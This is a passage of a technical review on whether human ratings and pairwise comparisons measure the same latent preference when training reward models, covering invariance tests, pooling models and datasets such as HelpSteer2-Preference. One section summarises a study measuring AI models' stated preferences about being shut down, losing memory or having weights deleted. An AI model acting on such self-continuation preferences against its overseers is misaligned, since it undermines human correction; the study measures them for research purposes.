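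The true difference between the groups' averages was 0.9, but the model with equal loadings and thresholds estimated it at 1.37 with 20% affected and 2.09 with 40%. Much of this increase is a change of unit, since the gap stayed at about 0.7 standard deviations of the American group throughout. The model made a more serious error in estimating how much the students varied. The American group's true variance was 1.6 times that of the Hong Kong group, but with 40% affected the model put the ratio at about 15.

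The same problem affects tests of single items. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people with the same latent value but from different groups tend to score it differently. The DIF is uniform if one group scores the item higher at every latent value, and non-uniform if the difference depends on the latent value. Chen, Jin and Wang (2017), in *Modified Logistic Regression Approaches to Eliminating the Impact of Response Styles*, describe a common test based on regression:

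log [P(Y ≤ j) / P(Y > j)] = b0 + b1X + b2G + b3XG

Y is a person's score on the item, X is their total score on the questionnaire, and G is their group. The total score stands in for the latent value, so the regression compares people whose latent values should be similar. The DIF is uniform if only b2 differs from zero, and non-uniform if b3 does.

Differences in response style can make the matching inaccurate. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, someone with an extreme style and a latent value of −2 gets the same total as someone with a mild style and a latent value of −1.5. In simulations without any real DIF, the test flagged the expected 5% of items when the groups had the same styles. When their styles differed greatly, it flagged 31% of items in a ten-item questionnaire and 39% in a twenty-item one. Matching people on the variance of their scores as well as the total reduced these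 figures to 9% and 8%. Jin and Chen (2019), in *MIMIC approach to assessing differential item functioning*, found false-alarm rates of 60% or more with another test and a different model of extreme responding. The same remedy reduced them to about 7%.

DIF analysis can find problems that a single severity correction for each rater would miss. *Rating the Raters* had nine AI models answer ten questions about social media comments and compared their answers with a scale based on human ratings. It estimated an overall severity for each model and a separate adjustment for each model on each question, and 30 of these 90 adjustments were statistically significant. The models labelled comments as hate speech more readily than their overall severity implied, but they were generally less ready to label comments as dehumanising or as calls for violence. Making each model stricter or more lenient on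 every question would improve its answers to one kind of question and worsen its answers to the other.

Reversing the order of the questions also made four of the nine models significantly stricter about what they counted as hateful. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the next more hateful category fell by almost half. The comments and the wording of the questions stayed the same, so the order alone caused the change.

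### How much invariance to demand

Researchers who compare countries disagree about how seriously to take a failed test. In 2021 the political scientist Christian Welzel and colleagues argued that non-invariance is an overstated problem and that much of it comes from the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. On a 1–7 scale, scores that average 4 can have a variance of up to 9, but scores that average 6.9 can have a variance of at most 0.59, which leaves little variation for the items to share. Two countries with very different averages can therefore fail the test even if people in both understand the questions the same way. Welzel and colleagues also found that countries' average scores were related to other national measures as theory predicts, whether or not the scale was invariant, and they considered this a more useful check than the invariance test.

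Bart Meuleman and colleagues replied in 2022 that factor models for ordered categories can already handle averages near the end of a scale. They added that relating scores to other measures across countries makes sense only if the scores are comparable, which is the point in dispute. They showed in two examples that ignoring non-invariance could substantially change a study's conclusions.

For training reward models, Meuleman and colleagues have the better case. A national average combines many people's answers, while a reward model has to rank individual answers, so a small shift in favour of long answers can change the ranking. Reward models also rarely have an independent check. Developers usually test them on more ratings or comparisons, which may contain the same shift.

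Welzel and colleagues are right, though, that a failed test doesn't show how much harm the failure does. With enough data, a test will detect a difference between almost any two groups. A developer needs to know how many decisions would change if they treated the groups, or the formats, as equivalent.

### From groups to formats

We can apply these ideas to ratings and comparisons by treating the format as the group. The answers can't have the same distribution, since one format produces a number from 1 to 7 and the other a choice between A and B. Equal error variances have no clear meaning here either. The other three levels still apply.

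Configural invariance requires each format to reflect a single latent value for each output. It fails if, for example, ratings reflect one value and comparisons reflect several. Metric invariance requires the gaps in value between outputs to be proportional in the two formats. It fails if accuracy counts for more in comparisons than in ratings. Scalar invariance requires an output on the border of acceptability in one format to be on the border in the other.

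Plain comparisons can't test the scalar level. They don't determine the zero point, so no set of choices could ever contradict scalar invariance, or support it. A researcher needs an anchor, meaning an extra question that ties the comparisons to a fixed point. The simplest is to ask of each output, "Is this acceptable or not?", both when annotators rate it alone and when they compare it with another. Then

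P(acceptable) = σ(κ(θ − τ))

where τ is the border of acceptability and κ is how consistently annotators apply it.

Suppose κ is 1 and annotators accept an answer 62% of the time when they see it alone but 73% of the time when they see it beside another. The distance between θ and τ has then grown from 0.5 to 1.0. Either θ rose because the answer seems better beside the other one, or τ fell because the annotators lowered their standard, and we can't tell which from the anchor.

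It helps a little to add a second anchor, such as asking the annotator whether each answer is better than no answer. If one border appears to move by 0.5 and the other does not, at least one standard has changed, because a change in θ alone would have moved both. If both move by 0.5, the ambiguity remains. *Rating the Raters* relied on a single anchor when it compared a scale built from AI ratings with the human one. It shifted the human scale until the question about a comment's sentiment was equally difficult on both. If the AI models had read that question differently from people, all the other questions would have appeared to shift by the same amount.

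Most training can do without the scalar level, but blocking every answer below a fixed standard requires it.

### A test for two formats

No published study appears to have tested invariance between ratings and comparisons for people's judgments of AI outputs. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) came close in its design, since the same eight people both scored and compared image captions. Their average scores correlated at 0.93 with reference scores, although individuals used the scale less consistently. Eight people are too few to show whether a result holds across different kinds of raters.

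*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people change their minds even when the format stays the same, so a proper test would have the same annotators judge the same outputs twice in each format. Most pairs should come from models of similar strength, because a wide range of quality can hide differences in how much accuracy and tone affect judgments in each format.

The researcher then fits two models to all the judgments. In the one-value model, each output has a single value, θ, which determines its chances of winning comparisons and, together with each annotator's own thresholds, its ratings. In the two-value model, each output has one value for ratings, θR, and another for comparisons, θC. Both models should allow for lasting differences in taste between annotators. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the answers to each prompt, so the researcher uses only the gaps between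 answers to the same prompt and estimates ρ, the correlation between gaps in θR and gaps in θC. The one-value model is the special case in which ρ is 1.

The repeats and the multiple annotators let the model separate random error from the latent values, so ρ needs no further correction for attenuation. The researcher can then test whether the two-value model fits significantly better. (A correlation can't exceed 1, so the usual p-value for this test is twice as large as it should be, and the researcher should halve it.)

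This test alone could mislead. A very large study might reject ρ = 1 when the true value is 0.995, and a small one might fail to reject it when the true value is 0.8. It is more useful to estimate ρ with a margin of error and work out what it implies for decisions. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the two latent values put a pair in opposite orders with probability arccos(ρ)/π, even without any random error:

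| Correlation ρ | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|
| 0.995 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 14% |
| 0.80 | 20% |

Even with a correlation of 0.95, the formats truly differ on about one pair in ten. Before collecting the data, the researcher should decide how much disagreement is acceptable.

If ρ is too low, the next step is to find out where the formats differ. This is a form of DIF analysis with format in place of group. The researcher adds features of the outputs to the comparison equation, beginning with length:

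P(A chosen over B) = σ(β(θA − θB) + γ(length of A − length of B))

Here θ must also fit the ratings, so the coefficient γ measures how much more, or less, length counts in comparisons than in ratings. If people favour long answers equally in both formats, γ is zero. If γ is 0.3 per 100 words and two answers have the same θ, people choose the one that is 200 words longer 65% of the time. The researcher can add similar terms for information density and tone.

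These terms can produce false alarms. If most long answers get a 7, the ratings can't separate the best of them but the comparisons can. In a model that treats the scale's steps as equal, this difference may then appear to be an effect of length, much as extreme responding can look like a problem with the items in the regression test for DIF. Modelling each annotator's thresholds reduces this risk. An apparent effect of length may also come from something correlated with it, such as the number of examples, so the researcher should include versions of the same answer that differ only in length. If many features are tested, some will appear significant by chance, so the researcher should check any significant ones on new prompts.

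In the last step, which returns to premise 4, the researcher estimates ρ, β and γ separately for chat and code, or for experts and crowd workers, and checks how much worse the model fits when they are forced to be equal across groups. If γ for length is 0.3 in chat and zero in code, a correction based on chat would wrongly penalise long programs. With partial invariance, the developer could then pool the code judgments directly and use a correction for chat. Without such checks, a reward model may fit an average that does not describe any rater. *PEBS* (2026) raises this concern about annotators who use a 0–100 scale in different ways.

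Even if ρ were 1 and every γ were zero, both formats could still share a bias, such as a preference for flattery. Carry-over from one task to the other could also explain some of the agreement. And a result for paid annotators might not apply to users who click a thumbs-up during a conversation.

### A crossed design with AI models

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied a similar design to preferences measured in AI models. The study shows how to separate the effect of a format from everything else, though it doesn't involve human raters. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations. The design was crossed, so each model answered about every outcome in all five formats, five times each.

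In one format, the model chose between two outcomes, and in another it predicted its own choice. In two others, it could collect points but faced a stated penalty, described in numbers in one and in words in the other, and Hung recorded the penalty at which it stopped. In the fifth, Hung asked the model directly how much of one outcome it would trade for another.

Hung then used generalisability theory, a method that divides the variance of the scores among its sources. Two of these sources concern what is distinctive about each model's preferences. One is the part that stays the same in every format, with a variance of 0.028. The other is the part that changes with the format, with a variance of 0.196. The share that depends on the format is therefore

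0.196 / (0.196 + 0.028) = 87.6%

after rounding. In simulated data with no format effect, this share averaged 28% because of noise and never rose above 44%, so noise doesn't explain the result. Leaving out any one format or any one model kept the share between 78% and 93%.

More repeats would barely have helped. Hung estimated how well a model's ranking of the outcomes would carry over to a new set of formats, on a scale from 0 to 1. The study as run scored 0.35. Doubling the repeats would raise this to 0.38, while doubling the formats would raise it to 0.52. If human judgments behave similarly, a developer who doubts a set of comparisons would learn more from adding some ratings than from collecting the same comparisons again.

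We might expect a smaller effect for human ratings and comparisons, because some of Hung's formats differ more from each other than a rating does from a comparison. The choices correlated at 0.99 with the predicted choices, and the two formats with points correlated at 0.86 with each other, but the choices correlated at only 0.01 with the format with costs in numbers and at −0.29 with the one with costs in words. Hung can't fully rule out that the negative correlation comes from scoring one format in the wrong direction. The 87.6% comes from only five of the eight models, because the other three, including Claude, gave too few usable answers. Hung also standardised the scores for each model in each format, which removes any overall shift, so the study is closer to a test of metric invariance than of scalar invariance.

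Individual outcomes also varied widely around the average. Preferences about human oversight carried over well from one format to another (0.89), but for four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights, Hung found no stable difference between models. Ratings and comparisons of AI outputs might similarly agree on accuracy but disagree on tone.

A human version would replace the models with annotators and the outcomes with outputs. Developers who want to know what people prefer on average would then look at the variance shared across annotators. In Hung's data, the variance between outcomes that all models and formats shared was 0.188, and the variance that changed with the format in the same way for all models was 0.312. Format therefore accounted for 62% of the preference variance that the models shared.

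*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that STONIC, another project on AI models, set conditions in advance for combining results from different ways of asking. Each way of asking had to be reliable, the models had to give enough usable answers, and results for an item in one format had to carry over to the same item in another. The data didn't meet these conditions. The median correlation within a model between questionnaire and free-text answers was only 0.04, so the researchers kept the results separate.

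## Statistical models that combine ratings and comparisons

Assuming that both formats reflect one latent value for each item, a developer can estimate these values by finding the ones that make all the recorded ratings and choices together most probable. This requires an equation for each format, a way to convert ratings into the units of the comparisons, and a rule for weighting each judgment. Several research groups have built such models, often for images and videos rather than text.

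### One score per image, with separate noise for each format

Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019), in *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, wanted to merge datasets of distorted images, some with ratings and some with comparisons. Their model gives each image a single score, q. For comparisons they use Thurstone's model and set the unit so that 75% of people pick the better of two images that are one unit apart. For ratings they assume that a straight line converts a rating m into the same units:

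a × m + b = q + noise, where the noise has a standard deviation of a × c × σ

Here σ is the noise in a person's impression of an image during a comparison, a and b do the conversion, and c measures how noisy ratings are relative to comparisons. The model estimates a, b and c along with the scores, so the data determine how much weight a rating gets relative to a comparison.

The straight line fitted well. For 60 compressed videos, average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the scores from comparisons alone, and c was 1.5. For TID2013, 22 people rated 175 of its more than 3,000 distorted images. The correlation was 0.90 and c was 1.24. The line failed only for a few of the most damaged images, which did worse in comparisons than their ratings implied. In a third dataset, LIVE, c was 0.8, so ratings were more precise than comparisons.

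As with answers from strong and weak chatbots, the high correlations are partly due to the wide range of quality in the material, from nearly perfect images to badly damaged ones. Adding the ratings also hardly changed the scores. For the videos and TID2013, the pooled scores correlated at 0.997 or more with the scores from comparisons alone, so these two datasets can't show whether pooling makes scores more accurate.

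The estimate of c also reflects any other difference between the formats. Suppose people consistently rate blurry images higher than their comparisons imply. The model has only one score per image, so the discrepancy counts as noise in the ratings and raises c. The variation among ratings of a single image can show whether this has happened. Inconsistent raters will disagree about each image, whereas valuing blur differently in the two formats will shift all the ratings of a blurry image in the same direction.

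A better test of pooling uses questions with known answers. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues applied their model to data from earlier experiments in which people either estimated quantities or said which of two was larger. The table shows the typical error of the resulting scores.

| Task | Ratings alone | Comparisons alone | Both | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 0.258 | 0.304 | 0.189 | 0.91 |
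| Ages of people in photos | 0.442 | – | 0.388 | 0.76 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.602 | 0.316 | 0.334 | 1.74 |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 0.785 | 0.953 | 0.892 | 0.81 |

(The comparisons of ages fell into unconnected groups, so they could not produce a single scale without the ratings.)

Pooling the two formats gave a lower error than the better format alone for distances and ages, but not for pitch or spelling. If the two formats' errors were independent and the model weighted them ideally, the pooled error would be about 0.20 for distances, 0.28 for pitch and 0.61 for spelling. The actual pooled error was close to this ideal for distances but much higher for spelling. People who miss a spelling mistake when counting will probably miss it when comparing too, so the spelling errors were probably not independent.

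### When ratings have to connect separate groups

In the original TID2013 experiment, people compared only distorted versions of the same picture, so no comparisons linked one picture to another. The researchers needed 15,000 extra comparisons to link the pictures. Comparisons of chatbot answers leave prompts unlinked in the same way.

Ratings can provide the links with less effort. *LEHA-CVQAD* (Gushchin, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) collected about 1.8 million comparisons of compressed video clips, always between versions of the same source video. For each source, other participants then rated the original and the versions that had done best, worst and about average in the comparisons. The study combined the two kinds of data with a Bradley–Terry version of the same model. The comparisons provide nearly all the detail within each source video, and the ratings determine how the sources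 stand relative to each other. The comparisons therefore can't correct a tendency to rate some sources more generously than others, such as sports clips over interviews.

A single conversion from ratings to comparison units may also be wrong. *The relation between MOS and pairwise comparisons* (2018), by some of the researchers who built the image model, reported a strong linear relationship between the two formats, but the line differed from one video to another. Comparisons between different videos improved the relationship. For chatbots, a point on the rating scale might similarly equal 0.8 comparison units for coding answers and 0.4 for poems. A model with a single value of *a* would then overstate the gaps between poems or understate the gaps between coding answers.

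Some study designs prevent ratings and comparisons from contradicting each other. *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026) is about light-field images, which record the direction of light so that a viewer can shift the viewpoint. People first rated each distorted image against the original on a four-step scale. The researchers then collected comparisons only for pairs that the ratings had left ambiguous, and kept images from different rating categories in the order of their ratings. They needed far fewer comparisons this way, but they can't detect cases where people would have preferred a lower-rated image to a higher-rated one.

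### A rating as a comparison with a threshold

In the image model, ratings and comparisons have quite different equations. Fageot and colleagues propose a model called SCoRa that treats a rating as a comparison too, between the rated item and a fictitious item whose value is θ0. Its two equations have the same form:

P(answer r when comparing B with C) ∝ f(r) × exp(r × (θB − θC))

P(rating t for A) ∝ g(t) × exp(t × (θA − θ0))

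A positive answer favours B over C in a comparison, or favours A in a rating. The functions f and g describe how often people would give each answer if the two values were equal, and the exponential shifts the answers towards the item with the higher value. Suppose a rating scale has five steps, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and g is equal for all five. An output at the threshold gets each rating 20% of the time. An output one unit above the threshold gets the top rating 43% of the time and the bottom rating 6% of the time. If the only answers are −1 and 1, the comparison equation reduces to the Bradley–Terry model with values measured in a different unit.

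SCoRa learns a threshold, θ0, from the data, which ties the ratings to the scale of the comparisons. This threshold is the same for every rating, so SCoRa can't give each rater separate thresholds as the graded response model can. Ratings from severe and lenient raters would need some correction before the model uses them.

SCoRa chooses the values that best explain all the answers, with a penalty for values far from zero. Fageot and colleagues prove that this problem has exactly one solution, and that raising an item's rating can never reduce its estimated lead over the threshold. Likewise, changing a comparison in B's favour can never reduce B's estimated lead over C. A new judgment raises an estimate only if it is more favourable than the model expected. If the answers have a limited range, adding or changing one judgment can shift the estimates by only a limited amount, which gives some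 protection against careless or malicious raters.

These guarantees concern only the calculation, so they hold whether or not ratings and comparisons share a latent value. If people reward flattery when rating but not when comparing, a higher rating for a flattering answer will still raise its pooled score, consistent with the theorem.

### When a mixed budget beat either format alone

Fageot and colleagues tested SCoRa on simulated judgments of 100 items. They first assumed that a rating and a comparison each used the same amount of the budget. Scores from ratings alone, comparisons alone and an even mixture were then about equally accurate at every budget, with comparisons slightly ahead.

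The researchers then changed several things to look for a realistic setting in which a mixture of ratings and comparisons would beat either format alone. They drew the items' values from a distribution with a few extreme scores. They measured accuracy with a weighted correlation in which an item counts about 150 times as much as one whose value is five points lower. They also collected the ratings first and used them to focus the comparisons on the items that seemed best. In the most striking version, all answers were binary, a comparison cost as much as eight ratings, and the model knew which of five groups each item belonged to. With a budget equal to the cost of 100,000 ratings, the weighted correlation was about 0.6 for either format alone and over 0.9 for a mixture. The mixture's correlation stayed close to 0.9 whether comparisons got 10% or 90% of the budget.

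Mixing ratings and comparisons did better because nearly all of the best items get a thumbs-up, so ratings barely distinguish them. In SCoRa's equations, an item three units above the threshold gets a thumbs-down about once in 400 ratings, and an item five units above it about once in 22,000, so telling them apart would take thousands of ratings. In a direct comparison, people would pick the better one 98% of the time. But comparing random pairs wastes most of the budget on mediocre items, so cheap ratings help by finding the items worth comparing.

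This explanation should apply beyond the simulation, but the size of the gain may not, because the budget was large enough to rate every item 1,000 times. More importantly for pooling, the simulation generated the ratings and the comparisons from the same θ. It therefore shows how much a mixture can gain if people have one latent value for both formats, but can't test whether they do.

### Raters with different preferences

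People may also want different things from an answer. Pearce and Erosheva (2023), in *Modeling Preferences*, allow for this by sorting judges into classes, each with its own set of values. The number of classes comes from the data. Within a class, each item has a quality p between 0 (best) and 1 (worst), and the same p appears in both equations:

average rating = M × p

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s × (pB − pA))

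M is the worst possible rating, and s measures how strongly the class agrees when it ranks items. If ratings run from 0 (best) to 4 (worst) and A and B have qualities of 0.2 and 0.3, their average ratings are 0.8 and 1.2. With s = 10, people prefer A 73% of the time. The ratings fix the zero point and the unit, which comparisons alone leave undetermined. Pearce and Erosheva intended the model for settings such as peer review, where a reviewer may score two papers equally and still rank one higher. Their model allows this, while some earlier methods required each judge's ratings and rankings to agree.

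The classes could hide a format effect if different people work in each format. Suppose one group of annotators only rates and tends to favour warm answers, while another only compares and tends to favour accurate ones. The model could put the two groups in separate classes, making the difference look like one of taste even if the format caused it. If every annotator uses both formats, each class has to fit both ratings and comparisons with one set of values, so a format effect shows up as poor fit.

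### Experts who judged in both formats

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the same experts rated and compared 50 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. The paintings came from three genres, with five experts for each. The experts first scored the paintings from 1 to 5, then took a two-day break before comparing 612 pairs from the same genre.

The experts agreed with each other more when comparing than when rating. Kendall's W, which is 0 for rankings with no common order and 1 for identical ones, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The comparisons took about 108 hours of the experts' time and the ratings took 7, but the larger number of judgments doesn't fully explain the higher agreement. When the researchers converted the scores into verdicts on the same 612 pairs, a version of kappa for several judges was still higher for comparisons,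 at 0.37 versus 0.31 for ratings. Practice may explain some of the remaining gap, because every expert did the ratings first.

The experts' habits in using the scale probably explain some of it too. Before rating, every expert studied reference paintings for each score level and could look at them again at any time. Even so, one expert gave 10% of the paintings a score of 1 or 5, while another gave 81% one of those scores. The experts judged different genres, which may explain part of this range but probably not all of it.

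To produce final scores, the researchers let the comparisons determine the order and used a few ratings to fix the scale. For each genre and quality, they picked up to six paintings that the experts had rated consistently at around 2, 3 or 4. These anchors pulled the values from the comparisons towards the right level, and a formula then converted each value q into a score:

score = 1 + 4 × σ(a × q + b)

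The paper reports that two ways of constructing these scores agreed on 98.5% of pairs. One used Elo, the chess rating system, which updates scores after each comparison, and the other used a Bradley–Terry model with ties. Both used the same comparisons and the same rating anchors, so the figure measures agreement between the two methods, not between ratings and comparisons. Without anchors, the methods agreed on 99.5% of pairs. However, the anchors brought the two sets of scores closer together, reducing the average difference from 0.28 to 0.16 points.

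The study's raw data could show whether ratings and comparisons measure the same preference. Each expert repeated ten ratings and 30 comparisons, so a researcher could fit the model with two latent values per item, one for ratings and one for comparisons, and estimate how closely they correlate. There are few repeats, and results for paintings may not apply to chatbot answers, but the study's design is close to what such a test needs.

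### What a weight between the formats does

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, combined scores and comparisons from AI judges. They used MT-Bench, a set of conversations for testing chatbots, with GPT-4 as the judge. Their model has one ability, θ, for each chatbot. The comparison equation is Bradley–Terry with added terms for position, length and a judge's favouritism towards models from its own company. The rating equation is a many-facet Rasch model, which includes the judge's severity. They then combine the two likelihoods with a weight, ω:

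L(θ) = L(comparisons | θ)^ω × L(ratings | θ)^(1 − ω)

A correct model doesn't need the exponent ω, because multiplying the two likelihoods already gives each judgment its proper weight. If ratings are noisy, their probabilities change little as θ changes, so they have less influence on the estimate of θ.

Katoch and colleagues set ω to 0.5, which amounts to the same thing. Taking the square root of the whole product doesn't move its peak, so the best estimates change only through the effect of a penalty that keeps them small. But Katoch and colleagues also warn that it is important to choose ω carefully. If another value predicts new judgments better, by more than chance would produce, the model must be wrong somewhere.

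The judgments may not be independent. If someone recorded every rating twice by mistake, the ratings would have twice the influence they should, and halving their exponent relative to the comparisons would correct this exactly. Ten scores that share one judge's bias create a milder form of the same problem.

Another is that the formats differ in precision. In Katoch and colleagues' equations, a one-unit gap in θ has the same effect in both formats, because neither has its own multiplier like the α and β used earlier. Suppose a judge's scores respond half as strongly to quality as its comparisons, so that a gap of 1.0 in comparisons appears as 0.5 in ratings. If both count equally, the pooled gap is 0.75. Raising ω brings it closer to 1.0, but by giving the ratings less and less weight. A separate multiplier would convert the 0.5 into 1.0 and keep all the information.

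The formats may also reflect different latent values. In that case, ω controls how much each value contributes to the blend, and no statistical procedure can determine the right blend. A developer could choose the ω that best predicts new comparisons or new ratings, but either choice would favour the format being predicted.

The paper's evidence on bias is mixed. The judge favoured longer answers and models from its own company, and correcting for these and other biases changed the order of about 10% of chatbot pairs. But if GPT-4 was the only judge, a model it favours looks the same as a better model. The corrections also raised the estimates for the favoured company's models, although removing favouritism should lower them.

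In simulations with 30 chatbots, the combined model generally recovered the true ranking from fewer judgments than raw win rates or average scores did. The combined model also corrects for bias, which the simpler methods don't, so the gain may come from those corrections rather than from combining ratings with comparisons.

### When to ask for a rating and when for a comparison

If both formats reflect one value, a developer can choose between them for each judgment. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) studies how to find the best few items on a limited budget. Its model has one latent value per item, a threshold for thumbs-up ratings, and a separate precision for each format. After every answer, the method updates its estimates and picks the rating or comparison with the largest expected reduction in selection errors relative to its cost. Near the end,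 it chooses based only on whether the next answer could improve the final selection.

In the simulations, a rating was correct 75% of the time and a comparison 85% of the time. The method used most of the first half of the budget for ratings, at first spread evenly across items and then concentrated on promising ones. In the second half, it switched to comparing items near the cutoff. For example, when selecting the best two of 40 items, by the end it was mostly comparing the second-best with the third-best.

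The benefit of adding ratings depended on how much of the budget each comparison used. When a comparison used twice as much as a rating, comparisons alone worked about as well as both together. When it used three times as much, the loss from choosing the wrong items grew by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone, but by only 43% to 88% with both. Ratings alone did worse than the adaptive mixture in every setting. A fixed schedule, with ratings for the first half of the budget and comparisons for the second, also did worse than the adaptive mixture in 22 of 24 settings, but by 29% at most. A small team could therefore get much of the benefit without the adaptive method.

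Goldberger and Rudi warn that a method that chooses between ratings and comparisons only by how much they reduce uncertainty will collect too many ratings. A rating helps reveal how good the items are on average, which makes every item's value less uncertain. But knowing the average doesn't help select the best items, because raising all the values by the same amount leaves their order unchanged.

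The time each format takes may differ from what the simulations assumed. In the TID2013 study, people took 7.7 seconds to rate an image and 3.4 seconds to compare two. With long chatbot answers, reading takes most of the time, so comparing two new answers could take about twice as long as rating one. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues recommend running a pilot study with both formats to estimate c. They suggest using ratings if c is below 1 and comparisons if it is above 1, though a developer should also consider how long each takes.

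Goldberger and Rudi also tested the method when its assumptions were wrong. In 16 of 18 tests with incorrect thresholds, incorrect accuracies or raters of mixed quality, the change in loss ranged from −9% to 27%. In the other two, the loss rose by 41% and 74% because people were much more accurate than the method assumed. But in every test, the simulated ratings and comparisons still came from one latent value.

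If the two formats measure different values, asking for ratings first could do more harm than averaging the two. Suppose raters give low scores to accurate but dry answers that people would choose in a direct comparison. The method drops these answers early and uses its comparisons on others, so it never collects the evidence that would have contradicted the ratings. SCoRa's steered comparisons carry the same risk. A developer can reduce it by setting aside some comparisons for randomly chosen outputs.

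### An example in which pooling helps and then misleads

Suppose answer A is accurate but dry, and answer B is warmer but less accurate. In comparisons, A's value is 0.5 higher than B's, so people choose A 62% of the time. A developer estimates this gap from about 27 comparisons, with a standard error of 0.4. The developer also has enough ratings to estimate the gap with the same precision, and their errors are independent of those in the comparisons. Averaging the two estimates reduces the standard error to 0.28.

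In the first case, the gap in the ratings is also 0.5. In the second, people who see one answer at a time value warmth more, so B leads by 0.7 in the ratings.

| | Shared value | Different values |
|---|---|---|
| A's lead in comparisons | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A's lead in ratings | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| A's lead after pooling, on average | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Chance of ranking A first, comparisons alone | 89% | 89% |
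| Chance of ranking A first, pooled | 96% | 36% |
| Expected loss on new comparisons, comparisons alone | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| Expected loss on new comparisons, pooled | 0.672 | 0.717 |

If ratings and comparisons measure the same value, pooling them reduces the chance of ranking the answers in the wrong order from 11% to 4%. If they measure different values, pooling them makes the answers look almost equal, although people have a clear preference in each format. More data would make this worse. With 100 times as many judgments, the pooled estimate would almost always put B first, even though the comparisons alone would almost always put A first.

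The developer doesn't know which case applies. One possible test uses the standard loss for comparisons, shown in the last two rows. The developer holds out some comparisons, fits the model to the rest, and then fits it again with the ratings added. If the ratings reflect the same value as the comparisons, adding them should improve predictions of the held-out comparisons. Here, adding them lowers the loss by 0.01 in the first case. In the second, it raises the loss by 0.035, to above the 0.693 that results from predicting 50% for every comparison.

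The developer needs roughly a thousand held-out comparisons, from many pairs, to reliably detect a gain as small as 0.01. Most of these comparisons should again be between answers of similar quality. The developer should also test whether comparisons help predict held-out differences between the ratings of answers to the same prompt.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also report that distances on the scale that merged TID2013 with LIVE had a rank correlation of 0.76 with people's choices between images from the two datasets. Those choices had helped to build the scale, so the correlation measures how well the model fits its own data, not how well it predicts new comparisons.

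If the predictions get worse, the residuals, which are the actual results minus the model's predictions, can help explain why. Suppose the developer fits the values to the ratings and uses them to predict 400 comparisons in which one answer is much longer. The model predicts that the longer answer will win 50% of the time, but it wins 59%, a residual of 9 points. The standard error is 2.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Length, or something correlated with it, affects comparisons more than ratings.

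The developer should first check whether the residuals depend on how good the answers are. In TID2013, the straight line failed only for the most damaged images, which suggests that the conversion between the scales may be curved at that end. A curved conversion could fix this while keeping a single value for each image. But if longer answers win too often against shorter ones with the same ratings, no conversion of the ratings will help. The model then needs either a separate term for length in one of the formats or a separate latent value for each format.

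## Training reward models on ratings, comparisons or both

A reward model has to score answers that nobody has judged, so ratings can improve it even if they don't measure quite the same value as comparisons. The model may learn from ratings which features of an answer people respond to, such as correct facts or a clear layout, and then learn from comparisons how much each feature counts. An improvement from training on both is therefore only weak evidence that the two formats share one latent value.

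### Two kinds of labels for the same answers

Most public datasets hold either ratings or comparisons, so switching from one to the other to train a reward model usually changes the prompts and answers too. In October 2024 NVIDIA released HelpSteer2-Preference, which has both kinds of labels for the same answers. Wang and colleagues showed annotators a prompt with two answers and asked them to score each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The annotators then chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They could reject both answers as invalid but couldn't call a tie.

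Three to five people judged most pairs. For each pair, the researchers kept the three preferences closest to each other, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these three preferences were more than two points apart, and the 22% whose rounded average was zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, rose from 0.49 for the raw preferences to 0.88 after this cleaning. Because the cleaning selected for agreement, the higher figure is weak evidence of how reliably people judge.

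The strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness scores. The same people scored and compared the answers in one sitting, so the correlation mostly shows that they were consistent. The comparisons added detail, because annotators still preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Some of that detail comes from the instruction to prefer the shorter answer if two were otherwise tied.

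### What training on both gained

Wang and colleagues trained several reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench. In some of them, they multiplied the usual Bradley–Terry loss by the strength of the preference:

loss = −m × log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If the model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 for a "slightly better" pair and 0.94 for a "much better" pair, so training gives more weight to strong preferences.

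| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |
| Ratings, then pairs made from the same ratings | 92.9 |
| Comparisons weighted by strength, then ratings | 92.2 |

Ratings and comparisons did about equally well once the loss took strength of preference into account. Training on ratings and then on comparisons scored 0.7 points higher than training on ratings alone. Using pairs made from the ratings in the second round added nothing, so the gain came from the comparisons themselves rather than from the extra training. Pushing the model's weights further in the direction the comparisons had moved them raised the score to 94.1, at that time the best of more than 140 models on the public leaderboard.

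The gain is small, though. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so a score near 93 has a standard error of about half a point. The researchers also reported whichever checkpoint of each model scored highest on RewardBench. Removing the pairs with wide disagreement made at least as much difference, raising the score from 92.7 to 93.7.

The ratings supply only a starting point in this procedure, so it also isn't pooling in the statistical sense. Nothing in the second stage, which trains on comparisons, keeps the model's output on the rating scale. After the first stage, its scores typically lay between 0 and 4, where 3 means mostly helpful. The final model's rewards on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer with a reward of −15 was as likely to be the rejected one as the chosen one. The comparisons made the model slightly better at ranking answers, but its scores no longer corresponded to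 levels of helpfulness on the rating scale.

### What a test made of comparisons misses

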